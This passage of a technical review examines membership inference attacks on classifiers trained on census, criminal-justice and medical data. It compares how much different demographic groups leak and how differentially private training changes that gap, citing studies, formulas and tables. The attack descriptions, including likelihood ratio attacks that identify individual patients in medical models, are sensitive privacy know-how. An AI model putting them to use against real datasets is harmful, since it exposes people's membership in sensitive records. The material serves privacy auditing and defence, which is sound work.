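An auditor can learn something about a group's leakage without building a real attack. A simple attacker sees only whether the model labels a record correctly, and guesses "member" if it does. This attacker's true positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training records, and the false positive rate is its accuracy on new ones. The attack advantage is the first rate minus the second, which is the overfitting gap. For Chang and Shokri's decision trees, it is about 0.12. The same calculation within one group gives this attacker's advantage against that group.

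Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version. If the loss can't exceed B, their attacker says "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss divided by B. The advantage is then

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\mathbb E[\text{loss on new records}] - \mathbb E[\text{loss on training records}]}{B}.$$

The theorem applies only to this attacker. A large gap proves that a model leaks, because at least one attack works, but a small gap doesn't rule out a better attack. Kulynych and colleagues show that the gap is also an upper limit on the attacker's advantage if the attacker can see only whether the model's answers are right or wrong. Most attackers also see the model's confidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the overfitting gap was 8 points, while the single-threshold attack, which uses that confidence, had an advantage of about 20 points.

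Zhong and colleagues trained a neural network as an attacker and published enough figures to compare its advantage with the overfitting gap. The gap was 7.9 points and the attack's advantage 8.2 on records from the Adult census data, 26.9 and 30.2 on hospital records, and 4.0 and 3.6 on records of criminal defendants from Broward County. The attack thus did little better than guessing membership from whether the model's answers were right, so its results may be a poor guide to what a likelihood ratio attack would find.

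Yeom and colleagues also built an extreme case to show that a model can leak membership without overfitting. A dishonest trainer uses a secret key to generate extra inputs and answers from each training record, and trains the model on those too. Someone who knows the key can query the model with the extra inputs and tell almost perfectly whether a record was in the training data, although the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

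Ordinary models can also have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy and leak more. Carlini and colleagues trained one model on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Both were perfect on their training images, but accuracy on new images was 90% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for ImageNet. The ImageNet model therefore overfitted far more, yet the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack at low false positive rates. The average success of the attacks did follow the gap. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* likewise finds that the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records tracks the success of the likelihood ratio attack. The gap and the loss ratio are useful for a quick check of a model, but which of two groups ranks as leaking more can depend on whether attack success is measured on average or at low false positive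 rates.

### How the ranking of two groups can flip

Suppose that in group A, training on a record shifts its score by a quarter of a standard deviation for every member. The best threshold gives an accuracy of 55%. In group B, an attacker can identify 2% of members' records with certainty but learns nothing about the other 98%. The best accuracy there is 51%. Measured by accuracy or advantage, group A loses more privacy.

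Now the attacker accepts a false positive rate of only 0.1%, which means one false alarm among 1,000 non-members.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 55% | 51% |
| Attack advantage | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member, with equal numbers of members and non-members | 69% | 95% |

Group B now has about nine times as many exposed members. Its figure is slightly above 2% because the attacker also flags 0.1% of the remaining members by chance. At false positive rates above about 2.6%, the order reverses and the attacker finds a larger share of members in group A.

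Carlini and colleagues use a similar example to argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy, and their experiments include a real case. An earlier attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers was 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.4% for the single-threshold attack. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the earlier attack found 2.2% of members, while the single-threshold attack found almost none. If one group contains more outliers than another, which group appears to lose more privacy could depend on the measure used.

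They consider accuracy inherently inadequate as a measure of privacy, since an attack that reliably exposes a few people is a serious violation even if it fails on everyone else. This is a good reason to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, but advantage can still be useful for comparing groups. In group A the attacker learns a little about everyone and might turn that into a confident guess by combining the model with other sources, so a group audit should report both figures.

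### Auditing every record with the same models

Yang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of a leave-one-out attack by tossing a coin for every record in each round. They train one model on the records that came up heads and another on the rest, then measure each record's loss under both models. After 200 rounds they have 400 models, and each record was in the training data for half of them. They can then use the losses to set a separate threshold for each record.

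They checked this against the exact method on 600 MNIST images, 60 for each digit, with up to 400 trainings per record. The average difference in attack accuracy stayed below 0.01. The two methods sometimes differed noticeably on individual records, but these differences were distributed similarly for every digit and did not vary significantly between digits (p above 0.4).

The check supports using the method for group averages on MNIST, though with 60 images per digit it could have missed a small distortion. The result may not carry over to groups with many outliers. Unlike the exact method, which holds the other records fixed, the approximate method changes them from round to round. Guépin and colleagues found that averaging over datasets can hide the records most at risk in a particular dataset.

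For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 images of each digit and ran three audits on ordinary training and on DP-SGD with an epsilon of 10. The audits differed only in how they set thresholds. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed digits, in percentage points of advantage.

| Thresholds | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 2.452 | 2.625 |
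| One per digit | 1.248 | 1.254 |
| One per image | 4.920 | 3.540 |

With either of the weaker audits, private training appears to widen the gap slightly, by 0.173 points in one and 0.006 in the other. Yang and colleagues give no error bars for these increases, but their own audit's figures varied by 0.18 and 0.13 points over five runs, so the weaker audits are best read as finding no change. With a threshold for each image, the gap shrinks by 1.38 points, which is much too large to be noise of that size.

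Yang and colleagues also argue that the weaker audits must be wrong because differential privacy should limit the disparity, but at an epsilon of 10 the guarantee allows two groups to differ by almost the full range of advantage, so a gap that grows from 2.5 to 2.6 points is consistent with it. The better reason to trust the audit with a threshold per image is that it can detect leakage that a shared threshold misses. Every digit has the same number of images, so the result shows how the choice of audit can change a conclusion, but not whether majorities or minorities leak more. Yang and colleagues studied that question by running the same audit on demographic data.

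### Why small groups need more trials

If an auditor tests 50 members and 50 non-members from a group and the attack performs close to random guessing, the standard error of the measured advantage is about 0.1, which is as large as the advantage against group A in the example above. With 5,000 of each, it falls to 0.01. An auditor with 50 of each would have to repeat the experiment about 100 times, with new people from the population each time, to get the same precision. Retraining on the same people removes the randomness of training, but the auditor still can't tell whether those people are typical of their group.

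Measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate takes even more data. With 50 non-members, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2%, so one experiment can't measure the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Running more trials doesn't correct an attack that is biased against small groups. Kulynych and colleagues tested for this bias with a "model" that ignored its training data and so could leak nothing. They gave the attacker the threshold that best separated members from non-members in each group. In a small group, some threshold will always separate them fairly well by chance. In a dataset structured like Chang and Shokri's, the attacker appeared to have a 4% advantage on a group of 50 records, and in other tests the false disparity grew as the group shrank. Attacks that took their thresholds from shadow models did not have this bias. Kulynych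 and colleagues think Chang and Shokri's conclusions still hold, because Chang and Shokri compared two models on the same groups, so the bias should cancel out.

Suleymanov and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs and checked the likelihood ratio attack against two threshold attacks. Averaging reduces random error, but both threshold attacks choose the best threshold for each subgroup using the data under attack, a practice Kulynych and colleagues warn against. Agreement between the likelihood ratio attack and the threshold attacks is therefore weak evidence that a small group's higher figure is real.

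The same bias affects the audit that sets a threshold for each record. Yang and colleagues chose each threshold from the same 400 trials they used to measure the attack's success. Even for a record that has no effect on the model, the best threshold for 200 losses with the record and 200 without it would show an average advantage of about 0.06. Some of the extra leakage they report over the weaker audits may therefore be an artifact. The gap between groups is less affected because every record has the same number of trials, so much of the bias cancels out.

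## Which groups leak most when training is not private?

When training is not private, small groups usually leak more than large ones. But some small groups leak no more than the majority, and groups of equal size can leak different amounts. The most extensive evidence comes from medicine.

### An audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, attacked models trained on seven clinical datasets. Two contain chest X-rays, and the others contain skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The datasets range in size from 16,523 images to 418,007 records.

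For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's data and about 100 had not. They split the data by patient because one person often contributes several similar records. Early experiments that split the data by record made attacks on patients with several records look weaker than they are.

They then fitted the two normal curves of the likelihood ratio attack to each record's scores, one for the models that trained on the record and one for the rest. The attack's AUC on that record is

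$$\mathrm{AUC}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and training on the record raises its average score by 1, the AUC is 0.76. If training raises the score by 3, the AUC is 0.98. A patient's figure is the highest among their records, since recognizing one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

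Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But a small share of patients in every dataset were highly vulnerable, and for some the attack was almost perfect. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. These patients were vulnerable even though the models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the researchers had taken steps against overfitting. Some emergency patients stayed highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

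Outsiders can carry out such an attack. According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the target's data, and models of their own based on similar data. Knolle and colleagues met the last requirement with a single public model when they attacked two openly available chest X-ray models, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These AUCs are hard to interpret because the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by recognizing the hospital, the problem that Humphries and colleagues identified.

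Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, where the researchers counted each image as one patient, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, and to 1 in 1,000 with a much larger vision transformer. It reached 1 in 10 when the image resolution for the transformer rose from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128, so model size doesn't explain all of the growth. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly on this dataset. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, however, the transformers exposed more patients and diagnosed less well than the smaller networks.

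### Who is in the riskiest 1%

To compare groups, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset and checked whether a group was more common among them than in the full dataset. An excess of 100% means the group's share of these records is twice its share of the dataset.

| Data | Group | Excess among the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Black patients | 31% |
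| Emergency department | patients with Medicaid insurance | 126% |
| Emergency department | patients with a cancer diagnosis | 18% |
| Mammograms | benign findings | 60% |
| Mammograms | findings suspicious of cancer | 1,179% |
| Mammograms | almost entirely fatty breasts | 90% |
| Mammograms | extremely dense breasts | 755% |

An excess of 126% means that about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records are in the riskiest 1%. For mammograms with suspicious findings, the share is about 13%. The mammogram models were trained on labels for breast density, not tumor findings, so the labels can't explain why these images stood out.

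For four of the datasets, Knolle and colleagues published 17 significance tests of whether a characteristic such as race, sex or insurance was distributed differently among the riskiest records. Thirteen showed a significant difference. The tests treat records as independent, but the mammogram dataset has about 18 images per woman, and the riskiest records may include several images of the same woman. The p-values for that dataset are therefore probably too small. Differences in breast density probably also explain some of the racial differences in that dataset.

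Large excesses occurred mostly in groups with less than 20% of the records, and the correlation between a group's size and its excess was weak to moderate. The measure itself produces some of this pattern. A group with 80% of the data can be at most 25% more common among the riskiest records than in the data, whereas a group with 2% can be 50 times as common. Even if size had no effect on risk, the largest excesses would appear in small groups. Majority groups were often less common among the riskiest records than in the data, which is better evidence that size affects risk.

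### Earlier measurements

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) had seen the same tendency in simpler data. In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, they attacked a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into 22 classes by race and gender. The attack was right for 89.9% of images of racial minorities and 62.8% of images of white people. It was right for 76.9% of images of women, who made up less than a quarter of the training data, and 68.2% of images of men. Because the classes were defined partly by race, people from small racial groups also belonged to classes with few examples. The experiment can't separate the effect of being in a small group from the effect of being in a small class.

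Truex and colleagues tested the effect of class size more directly with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They cut the automobile class to 1% of the training data, then raised its share in steps to 10%, where all ten classes were equal. Automobile images leaked less than the average image when the classes were equal, but more when they made up 5% or less of the data, and the difference grew as their share fell.

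Yaghini, Kulynych and Troncoso (2019), in *Disparate Vulnerability*, trained models on the Adult census data to predict which of ten age bands a person belonged to. They reported that the white majority was the least vulnerable racial group and that vulnerability differed between groups by a factor of up to 12.5. Much of that factor could be noise. Their measure of privacy loss compares members with non-members in each age band, partly by the group's share of each, and takes the largest discrepancy. Their samples contained about 57 people of "Other" race, or about six per age band, compared with nearly 600 white people per band. Random variation, relative to the count, is about ten times larger with six people than with 600, so the smallest group would show a far greater privacy loss even if the model leaked nothing.

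In the 2022 paper that grew out of this preprint, Kulynych and colleagues acknowledged that a preprint version had used a biased estimator and reported biased numerical results. In the new experiments, they guessed that a record was a member whenever its loss was below its group's average training loss. This attack had shown no bias toward small groups in their tests. They attacked 200 models of each type. The table shows the results for networks with 32 hidden neurons, trained to predict either income on the Adult data or hospital charges on data from Texas. The Texas data identify racial groups only by code number.

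| Group | Records in the dataset | Overfitting gap (points) | Attack advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: White | 38,903 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Adult: Black | 4,228 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Adult: Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Adult: American Indian or Eskimo | 435 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adult: Other | 353 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Texas: group 4 | 31,514 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Texas: group 5 | 10,883 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
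| Texas: group 3 | 6,451 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Texas: group 2 | 1,019 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Texas: group 1 | 133 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

In the Texas data, the largest group leaked least and leakage rose as groups got smaller, except that the smallest group leaked less than the second smallest. In the Adult data, two small groups leaked much more than the white majority, but neither the 435 American Indian or Eskimo people nor Black people leaked detectably more. Kulynych and colleagues found no significant differences between groups on either dataset when they used logistic regression, a simpler kind of model.

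Attack advantage follows the overfitting gap closely throughout the table, as it did for the attack by Zhong and colleagues. Differences between subgroups under either attack therefore probably mostly reflect how much the model overfits each one. Among the American Indian or Eskimo records, a likelihood ratio attack might find exposed individuals whom a test based on average loss misses.

### Why one record counts for more in a small group

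Suppose a model predicts each patient's chance of hospital readmission as their group's average rate, which is 50%. Adding one patient who was readmitted moves the prediction by about 0.01 if the group has 50 patients, and by about 0.0001 if it has 5,000. The shift is the patient's distance from the average divided by the group's size.

Suleymanov and colleagues extend this to trained classifiers with an influence function, a standard approximation for the effect of removing one record. Let n be the number of training records, $u_i$ the gradient of the loss on record i, and H the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the fitted parameters. The parameters fitted with record i differ from those fitted without it by

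$$\theta_{\text{with}}-\theta_{\text{without}}\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}u_i .$$

Multiplying by $a_i$, the gradient of the model's score for record i, gives the change in that score:

$$\Delta_i\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,a_i^{\top}H^{-1}u_i .$$

Up to this point only the total number of records matters. But H is an average over groups, in which group g has the weight n_g/n, its share of the data. If only the group's own records determine the parameters behind its predictions, then (n/n_g)H_g⁻¹ can replace H⁻¹, where H_g is the Hessian for that group alone. The total n cancels:

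$$\Delta_i\approx-\frac{1}{n_g}\,a_i^{\top}H_g^{-1}u_i .$$

Suleymanov and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which doesn't affect the size of the shift.

Replacing H is the critical step. Suleymanov and colleagues think any one of three conditions justifies it: the groups have distinct features, the model uses separate parameters for each group, or the decision boundary near a group depends mainly on that group's records. But the first condition isn't enough on its own. Even if one group's blood pressure is always high and the other's always low, a logistic regression with one coefficient for blood pressure fits that coefficient to everybody. A record from either group then moves the coefficient by an amount that depends on the total n, so the small group has no special disadvantage.

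The derivation also requires a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian. The Hessian of a large neural network is usually not invertible, because many combinations of parameters fit the data equally well. Decision trees have no gradients, but a similar rule holds for them. A tree predicts from the share of each label among the training records in the same leaf, so one record's effect depends on how many records are in its leaf. Members of a small group are more exposed if the tree puts them in small leaves of their own.

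Even where the formula holds, leakage should fall only with the square root of group size if the attacker's uncertainty comes from not knowing the other records. In the readmission example, one patient shifts the group's average 100 times less in the group of 5,000 than in the group of 50. But the average also depends on which other patients are in the data, and it typically varies by about 0.07 in the smaller group and 0.007 in the larger one. Relative to this variation, one patient's effect is only ten times weaker in the larger group.

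The Texas results show a much weaker relationship. The largest group has 237 times as many records as the smallest, so the square-root rule predicts a signal about 15 times weaker for the largest group. But the attack's advantage was 6.0 points on the largest group and 8.5 on the smallest. The network evidently learned much of what it used from all groups together. The formula explains why small groups tend to leak more, but it does not reliably predict the size of the difference.

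### Causes other than size

The last factor in the formula, the gradient of the loss, is large when the model predicts a record badly. The record of someone who resembles the rest of a small group may therefore leak less than that of an unusual person in a large one. *MACE* (2020) reports that, in one image-generating model, corrupted training images had a higher average risk than intact ones. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that when data contain many rare kinds of cases, a model has to fit unusual training records to do as well as possible on new ones. If that applies to rare diseases, accurate diagnosis requires some of the leakage.

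Groups can also differ in how hard they are to learn. Kulynych and colleagues generated artificial data in which the two labels were easy to tell apart in one group and harder to tell apart in the other. The harder group leaked more, and the difference was largest when it had 100 records and the easier group had 2,500. A small but significant difference remained when both groups had 2,500.

A spurious correlation can create a vulnerable minority within a group of any size. Suppose most X-rays of a collapsed lung show a chest drain because doctors had already treated the patient. A model may learn to look for the drain, which works for most patients but fails for those who have a collapsed lung and no drain. To get their training labels right, the model has to rely on details particular to their images, which helps an attacker tell that those images were in the training data. An audit by race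 or sex could miss these patients, because what sets them apart is the combination of their label and the missing drain.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) provides evidence that models learn details of particular patients. Including a patient's past records in the training data shifted the model's predictions on that patient's later, unseen records. This sometimes happened even when the patient's health had changed, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognize the patient instead of the disease.

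### Does a model expose groups because it can recognize them?

Models trained on X-rays can often infer a patient's sex, age or race from the image. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether this makes patients easier to single out, in which case removing the demographic information would protect them. They sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public datasets and used existing image models to turn the X-rays into lists of numbers, called embeddings. For each setup, they then trained 200 small classifiers to detect diseases from the embeddings.

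For every patient, they measured how well a simple classifier could read demographic traits from the embedding and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient was a member. On the first dataset, none of the 72 partial correlations between the two exceeded 0.035 in absolute value. On the second, the only notable association was that patients whose age was easier to read leaked slightly less in fully trained neural networks. Erasing the demographic information that a linear classifier can use did not reduce leakage either. In the most exposed setup, the attack's AUC went from 0.907 to 0.913. But the erasure was incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex almost perfectly.

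Leakage depended far more on how long the classifier trained. After five passes through the data, the attack had an AUC of 0.694, and 2.9% of patients had an individual AUC of at least 0.9. After 30 passes, the attack's AUC was 0.907 and 59.3% of patients had an individual AUC of at least 0.9, while diagnostic performance on new patients stayed the same. The patients who leaked most tended to have many findings, rare findings, or X-rays unlike anyone else's. But these traits explained at most 30% of the variation between patients when Askari and Golnari scored each patient by their average record or a random one.

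Demographic groups may still leak unequally. Askari and Golnari held group size and several kinds of atypicality constant when they calculated the correlations, and they did not compare leakage between groups. Small groups could leak more because they are small or contain more unusual patients. Their correlations count against the idea that a model exposes people by encoding their race or sex.

### Cases in which the larger group leaks more

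Kulynych and colleagues found several cases where a larger group leaked more than a smaller one without private training. In the Adult data, Asian or Pacific Islander people leaked almost five times as much as American Indian or Eskimo people, although there were three times as many of them. In the Texas data, group 2 leaked more than group 1, although it had nearly eight times as many records. But all four groups are small minorities, and the majority did not leak most in either dataset under ordinary training. It did in one experiment on the Texas data with a fairness constraint, where the attack's advantage was 1.6 points for the largest group and 0.8 or less for the others.

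The majority can also account for most of the exposed people even when its members have a lower risk. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of 100,000 patients, and 2% of its members, or 200 people, are among the 1,000 most exposed. The other 800 belong to the majority, whose risk is about 0.9%, less than half the minority's.

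## Do majority groups leak more under differentially private training?

There is little evidence that private training makes majority groups leak more than minorities. Private training usually shrinks the difference between groups, and the group that leaked most without it usually gains the most protection. In some experiments the larger group leaks slightly more under private training, but mostly by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the attacks in those experiments were barely better than guessing. The clearest example comes from a collection of online biographies, where the majority also leaked more under ordinary training.

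### Three claims about the same numbers

Suppose an attack has an advantage of 0.30 against a minority and 0.10 against the majority under ordinary training, and private training lowers these to 0.06 and 0.02. The gap between the groups narrows from 0.20 to 0.04, and the minority gains more protection, since its figure falls by 0.24 and the majority's by 0.08. But the minority still leaks three times as much as the majority.

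Private training removed 80% of the leakage from each group in this example. Whenever it removes the same share from both, the gap narrows and the group that leaked more gains more protection, but the order stays the same. If private training leaves a fraction p of the minority's leakage and a fraction q of the majority's, the order reverses only if

$$p\,A_{\text{min}} < q\,A_{\text{maj}},$$

where A is each group's advantage under ordinary training. With 20% of the majority's leakage left, the minority would have to keep less than 6.7% of its own. A narrower gap or a larger gain for the minority is therefore not evidence of a reversal.

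A majority group can also leak more than a minority group under private training without any reversal, if it already leaked more under ordinary training. Determining whether private training changed which group leaks more requires measuring both groups' leakage under both kinds of training.

### The gap usually narrows

Zhong and colleagues published such figures for neural networks trained on three datasets, with privacy budgets from 5 down to 0.3. They compared groups only among people with the same label, which gives twelve comparisons by sex or race. Each entry below is the attack's accuracy on the smaller group minus its accuracy on the larger one, in percentage points, so a negative number means that the larger group leaked more.

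| Comparison | Training records (smaller / larger group) | No privacy | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, common label | 6,512 / 10,493 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Adult, sex, rare label | 833 / 4,773 | 8.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Adult, race, common label | 2,654 / 14,351 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
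| Adult, race, rare label | 495 / 5,111 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Broward, sex, common label | 453 / 1,530 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Broward, sex, rare label | 249 / 1,375 | 2.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Broward, race, common label | 899 / 1,084 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Broward, race, rare label | 678 / 946 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
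| Hospital, sex, common label | 8,253 / 9,022 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Hospital, sex, rare label | 4,264 / 4,849 | 2.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hospital, race, common label | 5,051 / 12,225 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hospital, race, rare label | 3,022 / 6,092 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under ordinary training, the smaller group leaked more in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Differentially private training with an epsilon of 5 narrowed the gap in eleven of the twelve and brought the average difference to almost zero. This guarantee is loose, allowing an attack accuracy of up to 99.3%, but the models leaked far less than it permits. The protection did not reduce overall accuracy at this epsilon. On the hospital data, the attack's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.6%, while the model's accuracy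 on new records rose from 64.9% to 67.6%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random connections during training, and a penalty on large parameters. Both narrowed the gaps in a similar way to differential privacy, but neither provides a privacy guarantee.

Using their stronger audit, which sets a separate threshold for each record, Yang and colleagues found that private training reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups by about a third on three datasets. The gap fell from 0.42 to 0.27 points of advantage on the Adult data, from 0.90 to 0.59 on data about law students, and from 1.75 to 1.19 on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. But the measure doesn't show which group is more exposed, so these figures can't rule out a reversal in which group leaks more.

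Kulynych and colleagues used artificial data with 2,500 majority records and between 100 and 2,500 minority records. With differentially private logistic regression, they found no significant difference in leakage between the groups at any epsilon from 0.1 to 10, whereas ordinary logistic regression leaked significantly more about the minority when the minority had 100 records. Private training also lowered accuracy by 5 to 45 points, and a model that learns little from its training data leaks little about either group.

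The main evidence against a narrowing gap comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained decision trees with random noise added to the counts that decide how a tree splits and what it predicts. They averaged 25 runs and tried privacy budgets from 100 down to 0.01. On hospital records, the difference between women and men was close to zero without the noise and grew to as much as 0.2 with it. The difference also grew on the Broward data. They concluded that private training has no consistent effect on the disparity.

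However, the study measured only the difference in true positive rates, which ignores false positives. With strong privacy protection, its attack was close to guessing on all four datasets, so a large difference may only mean that the attack flagged more people in one group than in the other. The results are therefore poor evidence that private training widens the gap in leakage. They do show that it can change whom an attack flags as part of the training data, which might matter to people falsely identified as patients or defendants.

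### Who gains the most protection

Zhong and colleagues conclude that differentially private training gives minorities stronger protection. Their example compares racial groups within the rare label of the Adult data. When they moved from non-private training to training with an epsilon of 0.3, the attack's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.2% on the smaller group and from 57.3% to 50.6% on the larger one. They describe this as a reduction of 28% for the minority and 12% for the majority.

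Those percentages exaggerate the contrast because they include the 50 points of accuracy that random guessing would achieve. Measured by advantage, private training reduced the minority's leakage by 99%, from 0.396 to 0.004, and the majority's by 92%, from 0.146 to 0.012. The minority's leakage fell by more mainly because it started higher.

In the hospital comparisons by race, the cuts were even closer to equal. With an epsilon of 5, private training removed 89% of the leakage from each group among records with the common label. Among records with the rare label, it removed 89% from the smaller group and 91% from the larger one. In both comparisons, the smaller group's leakage fell more in absolute terms but remained slightly higher than the larger group's.

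These results support the claim that private training protects minorities more, if "more" means a larger fall in the attacker's success. They give little support to the idea that it favors minorities in some further way, which a reversal would require.

### Reversals no larger than the noise

The results of Zhong and colleagues do contain reversals. In eleven comparisons, the smaller group leaked more under ordinary training. Across the 55 measurements of those comparisons under private training, the larger group leaked more in 22, the smaller group leaked more in 28, and the two tied in 5. One would expect a similar split if both groups leaked equally and only noise decided the order.

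Most reversals are also small, at 0.1 to 0.4 points, and no comparison has the larger group ahead at all five budgets. The biggest reversal is 1.4 points, between women and men with the rare label in the Broward data, at an epsilon of 5. Zhong and colleagues tested each attack on a fifth of the training records and a fifth of the others, so they had only about 50 members and 50 non-members among these women. Accuracy measured in one run on 100 records has a standard error of 5 points. Even if the published figure averages 25 independent runs, the difference between the women and the men would have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

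Zhong and colleagues give no error bars, but their figures contain a rough check on the noise. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so an accuracy below 50% can't be a sign of leakage. At an epsilon of 3, the attack's accuracy on the larger racial group with the rare label in the Broward data was 48.5%. That is 1.5 points below guessing, a bigger deviation than the largest reversal.

Kulynych and colleagues tested real data for significant differences in leakage between racial groups. They trained 200 private logistic regressions at each of three privacy budgets (1, 2 and 10) on the Adult data, and did the same on hospital records from Texas. None of the six settings showed a difference at their threshold of p < 0.01. Ordinary logistic regression had shown none on these data either, so private training had no established difference to reverse.

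| Data | Epsilon | Attack advantage, all groups (points) | p-value for a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| Adult | 10 | 0.09 | 0.042 |
| Texas | 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Texas | 2 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| Texas | 10 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Three of the six p-values are close to 0.05, more than one would expect by chance, so there may be small differences between groups. Follow-up tests could identify which groups differ, but Kulynych and colleagues ran them only where the p-value was below 0.01. The experiment also could not have detected a small reversal involving the rarest groups. The smallest group in the Adult data has 353 records, about half of them in each training set. Even averaged over 200 models, its measured advantage has a standard error of about 0.4 points, more than four times the leakage of the whole dataset.

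Zhang and colleagues also report that the disparity on the Adult data shrank until epsilon reached 1, then reversed and grew. It remained small, with a difference in true positive rates below 0.04. For the comparison by sex, they write that men, the larger group, were more vulnerable before private training. A reversal would therefore make women more vulnerable, which is the opposite of private training shifting the greater risk to the majority.

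### Where leakage remains

If private training reversed the usual order, the remaining leakage should tend to be in large groups. Suleymanov and colleagues give some evidence on this, but they report only whether the attack's accuracy on each subgroup came within 2 points of 50%. They split every dataset into four subgroups by privilege and label, and trained each model both without a fairness method and with four different ones.

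A likelihood ratio attack on neural networks trained with DP-SGD, at an epsilon of 8, scored within 2 points of random guessing in 57 of 60 cases. The three exceptions were all in one subgroup of an artificial dataset, with about 50 of the dataset's 2,500 records. For private random forests, which combine many decision trees, the attack scored within 2 points of random guessing in 73 of 80 cases, and four of the seven exceptions were in that subgroup. These results fit the usual pattern, in which the smallest groups remain the most exposed.

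White defendants are a minority in the COMPAS data, so one of their results is another case of a minority leaking more, though it could easily be mistaken for a reversal. They attacked private random forests trained on these data with an epsilon of 3 and no fairness method, choosing the best loss threshold for each subgroup. The attack's accuracy was more than 2 points from guessing on white defendants, both those who reoffended and those who didn't, but not on the other defendants. At an epsilon of 5, it was more than 2 points from guessing only on white defendants who didn't reoffend.

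The measured leakage may not be real. Kulynych and colleagues showed that choosing an attack's thresholds on the same records it attacks inflates the results for small groups. With 500 members and 500 non-members, such an attack has an average accuracy of about 52% on a model that leaks nothing, and 52% is the cutoff Suleymanov and colleagues use.

The data on law students contain a possible exception in the other direction. With DP-SGD and no fairness method, white students with the unfavorable label were above the limit and non-white students with the same label were below it, although white students are the majority in these data. But this attack also chose its thresholds on the records it was testing, and the networks had learned almost nothing about these students, classifying less than 5% of either subgroup correctly. The difference between the subgroups could also be very small, with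 one just above the limit and the other just below it.

### Overfitting gaps in six comparisons

Naidu (2026) gives the most detailed figures in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, having trained small neural networks with DP-SGD at five privacy budgets and repeated every run with 50 random seeds. Naidu uses each group's overfitting gap as a proxy for its leakage, as part of a proposal to compare a group's exposure with how much it benefits from a model.

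Two of the datasets cover income in the United States: the 1994 Adult data, and data on 50,000 people from California, Texas and New York in the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS). Naidu also used the COMPAS data and a set of online biographies, which the model had to classify as belonging to professors or nurses. The table gives the overfitting gaps in percentage points, with the larger group first. For the ACS data, the order assumes that men are a slight majority, as they are among US workers, and that white people are the majority in the three states.

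| Data | Groups (larger / smaller) | No privacy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | men / women | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.31 |
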